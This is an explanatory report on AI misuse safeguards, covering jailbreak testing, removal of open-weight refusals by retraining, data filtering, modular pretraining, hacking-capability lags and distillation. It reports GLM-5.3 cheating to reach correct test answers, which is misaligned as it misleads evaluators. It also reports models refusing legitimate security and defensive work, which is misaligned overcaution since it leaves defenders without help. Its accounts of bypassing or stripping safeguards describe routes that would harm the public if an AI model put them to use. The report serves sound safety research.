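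Developers can respond to suspicious use before they are sure enough to ban the user. OpenAI reviews accounts that pass certain risk thresholds, sometimes with human staff, and can monitor them more closely or apply stricter blocking. With Astra, it also made the model more cautious for users it had flagged as higher risk. Each failed attempt can therefore make the next one less likely to work, whereas learning from failures makes an attacker more likely to succeed. But a security researcher whose normal work looks suspicious may get the same treatment.

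Fast retraining limits how long a successful jailbreak lasts. If an attacker needs one day to find a jailbreak and the developer needs six to notice and fix it, an attacker who starts again after each fix has a working jailbreak six days out of seven, or 86% of the time. If finding one takes six days and noticing and fixing it takes one, the share falls to 14%. Stronger classifiers and faster repairs make each other more valuable. Noticing is probably the hard part, because criminals don't report the jailbreaks they find, as AISI does.

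### From expert testers to criminals

A test result such as "seven hours" is the time one skilled team needed for one bypass under particular conditions, and it doesn't predict how long a criminal would take. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. But a novice may not have to develop one, since the jailbreak that took AISI's expert 10 minutes was already public. Public jailbreaks work less well against the best safeguards. When one outside partner tried 30 of them on Fable 5, the model complied with none of the partner's harmful single-question requests about hacking.

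Unlike real attackers, authorised testers also don't have to hide from the police. But they may have only a few days before a launch, while a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service can work for months after it. No developer knows how many attackers are trying or how many give up, so nobody can use the hours of expert effort in a test to estimate the rate of successful crimes.

Getting an answer is also only part of causing harm. AISI cautions that its measure of a model's compliance doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. But in other AISI research, non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a laboratory procedure with viruses, compared with people who had only the internet. They would still need the materials, a laboratory and the skill to carry out the plan. With hacking, the model can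 carry out many of the steps, so there may be fewer obstacles between a jailbreak and an attack.

Public claims of a jailbreak can exaggerate what the attacker got. SecurityWeek reported a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and replied that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of them, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get genuinely dangerous content. The review is some evidence that serious bypasses were rare, but it might have missed a jailbreak good enough to get past the classifiers.

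## Experiments on models that anyone can download

Any lasting protection for an open-weight model has to be in the file that people download. The most common kind is training the model to refuse harmful requests.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI downloaded it and tested its refusals (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). The model refused most of 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed.

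CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten longer tasks that required using software tools to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack. The tasks did not state a malicious purpose, and the model refused none of them. Its refusals apparently depended more on how a request was worded than on what the work could be used for. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones.

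SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, tested models on hacking and dual-use biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This result is more extreme than CAISI's from its 30 requests, probably because the tasks were different.

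A model that rarely refuses can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after leading American models declined to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it tested the model with its refusals intact, and anyone with the weights can remove them. A high refusal rate therefore mainly protects against people who don't alter the model.

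### Safeguards that come off

Researchers have tried for years to build safeguards that survive retraining. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of retraining, or fewer, could consistently undo the existing methods. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and its weights are then adjusted slightly.

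Retraining can remove a safeguard even when nobody intends it to. When O'Brien and colleagues took models protected by circuit breaking and trained them on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the protection quickly stopped working. This is probably because safety training at the end of development changes how a model behaves but leaves most of its knowledge intact. A company could therefore remove a safeguard by accident when it adapts a model to its own documents.

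### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering removes harmful material before training, so the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues, most of them from AISI and the research group EleutherAI, tested this with biology material.

To define harmful material, the researchers used 24,453 documents on related but fairly harmless subjects as a stand-in for real weapons information. A language model extracted key terms from these documents, and a simple program flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. It flagged about 8% of the documents in the main part of training. The strictest version of the filter deleted every flagged document. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last part of training and cleared nearly half of them as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the whole training run.

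The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on either the filtered or the complete data. They tested the models' knowledge of the stand-in subjects with a public multiple-choice test. The test was flawed, since anyone who always picked the longest answer would get 46% right. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also made a harder version in which a model couldn't compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

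Finally, the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) from the subjects they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with the best safeguards added after training.

This is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost around $100 to rent at $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They think the greater obstacle would be finding good material to train on. The stand-in documents and their test questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous documents might be much harder to assemble.

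Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and supplied each one with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text. A person who can find the right paper could read it without a model, so the model may add little, though it would add more if the person couldn't understand the paper.

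In a failed attempt to go further than filtering, the researchers added false information about the dangerous subjects to the training data, expecting this to make the models harder to retrain. Instead, it often raised the models' scores on the test, possibly because even false biology taught them to recognise the kind of answer that was correct on the test.

These were small, text-only models that hadn't been trained to hold a conversation, and a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone in a laboratory. But the experiment does support the specific claim that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of the training data. Other researchers had filtered out toxic language with much less success. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model doesn't need any particular fact to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request.

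### Knowledge in removable modules

Filtering gets expensive when a developer wants several versions of a model. A company that wants to give virology knowledge to vaccine researchers but not to the public would have to train two models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a cheaper method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which trains one model and puts knowledge of each sensitive subject in a part that the developer can delete.

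A language model processes text in a series of layers. GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer. With four subjects, the output of the expanded part of a layer is

E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h) + m₅E₅(h),

where h is the input, E₁ is the shared core, E₂ to E₅ are the modules, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

During training, a virology text switches on the virology module, which always learns from it. The rest of the model (the core) learns from the text only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment. General texts always train the core, and occasionally switch on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without one. When the developer later deletes the virology module, the model loses much of its knowledge of virology.

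The four subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's specialised code. Using models with 800 million parameters, Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with several alternatives:

- Separate models trained on filtered data gave the standard to match, but five versions needed five training runs.
- Small add-ons, trained for each subject after the main model was finished, did about as well as GRAM. They worked less well when several were on at once.
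- Retraining a full copy of the model for each subject gave similar results, but the developer then had to run several models.
- Unlearning, which tries to erase a subject after training, seemed to work until a little retraining brought most of the knowledge back.

GRAM came close to the filtered models at about a fifth of their training cost. Its modules also worked in combination, so one model with four modules has 16 (2⁴) possible versions.

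The researchers measured a model's knowledge of a subject by how well it predicted text on that subject. A score of 1 means it did as well as an ordinary model trained on everything, and 0.6 means it did as well as the ordinary model had after 60% of its training. In an early trial with children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the topics it kept and scored 0.61 on one it removed, compared with 0.96 and 0.65 for filtering. A removed topic can still score this high because a model that has learned English can predict much of any story.

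GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. With only half of the training data labelled, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, where lower is better, and filtering scored 0.85 because the model still trained on the unlabelled texts. Once a GRAM module has specialised in virology, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology texts. This could be an advantage, since no developer can label a large part of the internet perfectly.

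Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. As the models grew, they fell further behind ordinary models on the removed subjects but stayed close on general text and virology. This is encouraging because larger models might have inferred more of the missing knowledge from the rest of their training. The researchers trained the two largest sizes only once each, and GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters was unexpectedly high, which they attribute to its settings.

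The retraining test was also much easier than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. It used about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer, and Roland and colleagues expect some of the knowledge to return with more retraining. They also did not test hacking directly. The cybersecurity data was research papers, so a low score means the model was worse at predicting such papers, not necessarily that it was unable to break into a computer.

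If the method works for the largest models, a developer could host the complete model for verified users and publish a copy without the sensitive modules. Nobody could switch those modules back on in a downloaded copy, because their weights wouldn't be in the file. But the shared core would still hold some knowledge from the sensitive texts, because it was trained on them part of the time.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

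In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It planned to use that time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments.

Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise, and in the company's own tests it scored 84.5% at this, slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But the model had also become much better at exploiting flaws, which Z.ai hadn't intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building an attack, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 but still well below Mythos 5's 78%. Z.ai's figures seem plausible, since CAISI had measured a similar 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on its own version of ExploitBench.

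Two weeks is enough to find some faults in a model and warn the maintainers of important programs. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and said its models had already found more than 2,400. But in the earlier example of 10,000 hospitals that fix half of their remaining vulnerable systems every two months, about 84% of the hospitals would still be exposed after a two-week delay.

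Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. People could therefore also remove any refusals that Z.ai strengthened in those two weeks.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the filtered training data

Moonshot AI tried to reduce the capability itself. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as an earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, with much more post-training. Post-training comes after a model has learned from a huge general collection of text. In much of it, the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

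Moonshot noticed that the model got better at hacking as post-training grew. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material mixed into the general data used midway through training and to security tasks the model practised. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages for the version it planned to publish, but kept the general programming tasks.

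It then gave models an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Models had three attempts to build a working attack for each flaw.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the removals | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is unusually informative because developers rarely train a model with and without a safeguard and publish both scores. The removals doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the extra training had raised the score by 57.2 points, and the removals lowered it by only 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain. Maier points out that 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can download.

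All the scores in the table come from Moonshot, but outside testing supports the conclusion that the released model is still good at hacking. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported a test on simulated company networks. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) says that K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on a small network in three of ten attempts and the restricted Mythos 5 did so in two, a difference too small to rank them. A successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Neither model got through the hardest network, and none of the networks had people defending them, so a well-protected company might be much harder to attack.

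K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of AISI's hacking tasks, and AISI didn't have to jailbreak or alter it. When AISI and CAISI tested its predecessor, K3, together, that model's safeguards also didn't block attempts to build attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that closed models released at least three months earlier were still better. Moonshot didn't promise that the model would be harmless, and its rule sets no fixed limit. Each time a company releases a stronger closed model, Moonshot can publish a stronger one too, even if the closed model has classifiers and identity checks that a downloaded model lacks. Moonshot defends its approach by arguing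 that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old programs that rarely get a security review.

### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the *Deep Ignorance* models' data from the start of training. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and filtered only the data used in later training. The disappointing result for K3.1 Pro is therefore not a fair test of how much filtering all the training data could limit a model's hacking ability. Such a test would be expensive, since K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models.

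Even a complete filter would probably work less well for hacking than for biology. A model is unlikely to work out an obscure laboratory method from general reading, but much of what it needs to attack a program is ordinary programming knowledge, such as how software uses memory and responds to unexpected input. Developers can't remove that knowledge without making the model worse at writing and repairing software. Roland and colleagues warn that when a harmful ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly.

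A model can also learn to hack by practising. GLM-5.3 became much better at building attacks because its training rewarded success. Filtering out documents doesn't remove what a model discovers through trial and error. Moonshot also removed security tasks from its model's practice, but the model still practised a great deal of general programming.

*Deep Ignorance* found that a model can still use dangerous information that was left out of its training if the user supplies it. This weakness is probably worse for hacking than for biology. An attacker who wants to break into an open-source program can give the model the program's code, which contains the flaw. In biology, the missing information may be in a paper that the user can't find or in the experience of a few specialists.

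Filtering therefore looks most useful for pathogens, where the specialist knowledge to remove is fairly small and misuse is hardest to defend against. Moonshot could have removed more hacking knowledge, but programming is one of K3.1 Pro's main selling points. On one test of coding agents, it scored 65.7%, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Constantin. A company competing that closely has little commercial reason to sacrifice general programming skill to make its model safer.

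## How fast others catch up, and by what means

Moonshot defended publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro by pointing out that closed models at least three months older were still better. The capability lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a leading developer's model and when it appears in a follower's. If the follower publishes its model's weights, the lag is also how long defenders have before attackers can get the capability without the leader's safeguards. Researchers have published figures for the lag ranging from about two to ten months.

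### Counting the months

Researchers measure how far followers lag behind leading models by giving both the same tests. They find the first leading model that did at least as well as a given follower and count the time between the two releases. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) did this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models of different ages on one scale. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, 2026, the model performed at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 nobody had published a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

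The lag of open-weight models grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better one, and then it drops. Suppose better models appear every 60 days and each is 64 days behind when it comes out. The lag then rises from 64 days to 124 before falling again. It is 64 days if measured only on release days and 94 if averaged over every day. The release-day figure is more useful to defenders, because attackers can start using a model on the day its weights appear.

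At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1, 2026. Ergo's longer lag gives defenders no extra time, because anyone who wants a better model can download K3.1 Pro.

### AISI's tests of hacking

General indexes are a poor measure of any one dangerous ability, so in July 2026 AISI published a comparison based only on hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight usually need a specialist with ten or more years of experience.

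GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months.

AISI also tested the models on longer attacks. One was a 32-step attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was new. So V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the leaders on this test.

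AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months comes from GLM-5.2's results on the two kinds of test. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't keep to a long plan.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to use:

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
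| One run on a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

The costs for short tasks cover only the tasks that both models in the row solved every time. An attacker could buy about 71 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one run of Opus, but this wouldn't help much if V4-Pro got stuck at the same step each time. AISI used developers' advertised prices, so someone who runs a model on rented chips might pay more or less.

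In December, AISI reported that the gap had broadly held. K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new and better-protected networks. Claude Mythos 5 had come out in June, about five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.

### Other measurements

Epoch AI measures the lag with a general index that combines many tests. In October 2025, it reported that open-weight models had been an average of 3.5 months behind the leading models since January 2023 (90% confidence interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months). In May 2026, it put the average for the year so far at four months.

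This doesn't necessarily mean that open-weight models had fallen further behind, because the first estimate was imprecise and Epoch AI had changed its method. For the May figure, it took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the most recent date when the leading model wasn't significantly better. To allow for chance, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. It used a generous rule, counting an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months.

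Epoch AI also has a separate index for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index in October 2026, matched the scores of the leading closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, measure that lag back from October. Z.ai had planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, so the lag at release was probably closer to five months, well within AISI's range.

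CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was more cautious in some ways. CAISI agreed with AISI that the model was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. But it found GLM-5.2 significantly worse at hacking than the strongest American models, and rated its overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI therefore found a shorter lag in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch AI found the opposite.

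Some researchers measure models by how long a person would need to do the tasks they can complete. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks and found open models about 5.7 months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months for a wider range of tasks. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its figure is similar to the others.

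These lags also show how much better the leading models are at a given moment. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every d months, and followers are L months behind, then the leaders can complete tasks 2^(L/d) times as long. Mozilla's doubling time for closed models is 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means the leaders can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. Lyptus found that the length of hacking tasks had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, which equals the lag it found, so the best closed models could handle tasks about twice as long as the best open ones.

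| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average since January 2023 | 3 to 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
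| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on a simulated network |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months on short tasks, over 7 on a simulated network |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

### Why the figures differ

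How far behind a model appears depends on the test. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at release. But NIST, the agency that CAISI belongs to, reports that K3 never achieved the most serious result on the hacking test ExploitBench, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 managed this in 0 of 41 trials, while the models that were best at hacking managed it in 20 on average. Anyone who had judged K3's hacking ability by its general score would have badly overestimated it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test that asks models to reason about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

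Easy tests can hide a lag completely, because they can't separate models that get nearly everything right. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on problems from a school mathematics contest, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8's 95.7%. But on PortBench, where models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

PortBench also differs in that CAISI hasn't published it. Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, deliberately or by accident, without making them equally good at similar work. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI's PortBench results put it well below the older Opus 4.6. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of tests and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Epoch AI also thinks open-weight models do worse on private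 tests, and that its index may therefore understate their lag.

A model can get the right answer without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had cheated to reach some of its correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). If graders count such answers as successes, the model will seem closer to the leading models than it is.

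Reasonable methods give very different estimates of how far Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, lagged behind the best closed model. Epoch AI's index puts the lag at zero, and Raschka's puts it at 71 days. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* uses different tests for different periods, because old tests become too easy. It finds that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, when GPT-4o was seven months old.

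Test results also depend on how much computation testers allow. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3-Codex generate ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of hacking task it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. AISI set the same limits for every model, but it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight ones and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them. Attackers who specialise in one open-weight model could make that effort.

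### What leaders keep private

All these lags start on the day the leading model was released or announced. The developer may have had the capability for months before then, which would make the true lag longer than the published one. Outside defenders benefit from those extra months only if the developer shares the model or warns them about it. Raschka's index includes only publicly available models, so it leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected partners.

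Safeguards can also make a leading model look weaker than it is. Mozilla notes that the index it uses scores Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers get them, including any fallback to another model. When Fable 5's classifiers block a test question and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, Fable 5's score probably falls. An open-weight model may then seem to have caught up with Fable 5 when it has only matched Fable 5's performance with safeguards on. CAISI avoids part of this problem by testing closed models with those outer safeguards switched off.

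### Sudden jumps and broken trends

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest improvements in AI hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI warned that it couldn't predict how long open-weight models would take to match these two, because its estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag came from comparing open-weight models with closed ones from before this jump.

Catching up took about as long as before. In September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its researchers concluded from tests that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). Anthropic sells a competing model and has an interest in stressing the dangers of one without its safeguards, but other figures fit its conclusion. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, close to the 57.2% that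 Mythos Preview scored in CAISI's. The two organisations ran the test differently, so the small difference in scores means little.

Past trends in the lag have been a poor guide to its future. Dborin, in *Prediction*, extended one such trend and forecast that an open model would draw level with the leaders on December 3, 2026. Raschka measured the lag on that day at 93 days. Mozilla's figures could be used to make a similar forecast. It estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would close the 1.74-fold gap in task length in about 11 months. But Mozilla says the gap resets with every round of releases, and one strong release by a closed laboratory could undo months of catching up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2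 scored higher than the trend in Epoch AI's index would have predicted.

Someone planning repairs to a hospital's software should therefore use the lag for hacking at the time of release, which has been about four to seven months. Assuming about four months is safer. An attacker who only needs to complete short tasks may not have to wait for a model that can take over a whole network.

### Rivals that were already close

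Other leading companies can catch up much faster than open-weight developers. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. No earlier model had completed the attack on The Last Ones. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. It concluded that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

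In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles, with 70.5% against 65.6%, but Mythos Preview was well ahead on ExploitBench, with 57.2% against 40.7%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that early comparisons missed this lead because scores on many of the tests were already close to the maximum. Some testers had also used an earlier version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5.

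OpenAI almost certainly developed the capability independently, since it had too little time to copy Mythos Preview. Companies with similar methods and computing power can reach a capability at about the same time. If one company restricts its model, it then delays access to the capability by only a few weeks, unless its rivals restrict theirs too. However, GPT-5.5 is a hosted model, so its release gave attackers less freedom than a downloadable model would have.

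### Cheaper computing and shared methods

Developers with less money also benefit from coming later. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, took about a fifth as many and scores far higher on Epoch AI's index. This helps explain how Chinese developers can stay within months of the leaders with far fewer chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China.

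Cheaper computing may not fully explain how fast others catch up. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored almost as well, with 148 points to GPT-5's 150, after training with about 5.8 × 10^24 calculations, or 9% as many. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, which would have reduced it only to about 43% in that time. Moonshot therefore used about a fifth of the computing that the trend predicts. It may have had unusually good methods, trained with the tests in mind or learned from the answers of stronger models. The comparison might also be wrong, because Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

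Some methods spread because developers publish them. DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model, so other developers didn't have to work out the method themselves. Even without a paper, developers could tell from o1-preview that the approach worked. Knowing this can save them from spending years on the wrong idea.

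Staff who change employers can also spread methods and knowledge of failed experiments, which companies rarely publish. This spread is hard to measure because a company may not know how much of a new employee's advice came from their last job. It is also harder to restrict than chip sales.

American companies also borrow from Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. They can download the weights, so they don't need to train on a hosted model's answers.

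### How distillation works

To distil a strong model (the teacher), a developer sends it questions, discards the poor answers and trains another model (the student) on the rest. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes an example from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

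Distillation is attractive to developers who are short of chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team can ask an American model one expensive question, keep the answer, and train on it repeatedly. The answers can include plans as well as facts. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at a university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on a programming problem, and trained a smaller model to make such plans.

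But the student doesn't learn everything the teacher can do. It learns mainly from the kinds of question the developer asked, and it must already be fairly good to benefit from difficult answers. Qwen2.5-72B had gone through its own expensive training before the researchers in Shanghai used it. Distillation therefore reduces the need for computing power but doesn't remove it. The researchers also warned that relying on distillation too much could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for somebody else's next breakthrough.

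Moonshot's Kimi K3 may have acquired only some of Claude Fable's abilities. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's best answers. The Decoder suggests this could explain why K3 did so well on general tests but so badly at building attacks, since Moonshot might have collected mostly general and programming answers. If so, Fable 5's safeguards may have contributed by passing hacking requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

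A simpler explanation is that Moonshot hadn't yet trained K3 much on security tasks. Either way, K3.1 Pro was much better at hacking a few months later. Blocking the distillation of a dangerous skill may gain little time if the student model can learn it by practising.

### How much distillation explains

The US government and American AI companies describe distillation as a serious problem. Anthropic's February accusation involved 16 million exchanges, about 3,000 times the 5,000 answers in the Shanghai experiment. On September 8, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. A US official told Reuters that the government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap.

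Two people familiar with how Chinese developers work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. American officials raised the matter at a meeting in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific.

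Both sides have reasons to prefer their own explanation of why Chinese models do well. American companies want less competition from cheaper models. AsiaOne notes that distillation could weaken American limits on chip sales, so officials who support those limits have a reason to blame it for Chinese successes. Chinese developers want credit for their own work, and their government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for factories.

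Distillation isn't illegal, and developers elsewhere use it too. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, but breaking those terms is different from stealing a model's weights. The papers Reuters found show that the practice is common in China, but not how much of the ability of a model such as K3.1 Pro came from it, because they mostly describe smaller models and modest numbers of answers.

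The measured lags don't show whether distillation is the main cause either. AISI found that the lag broadly held during 2026, when it should have grown if distillation were the main cause and American companies had become good at stopping it. This could mean that Chinese developers don't depend much on distillation, or that they kept finding new accounts when companies banned the old ones. A clearer test would be to train two versions of the same model, one with answers from American models and one without, as Moonshot did when it removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro. Only the Chinese developers could run this test on their own models, and they have little reason to publish the result.

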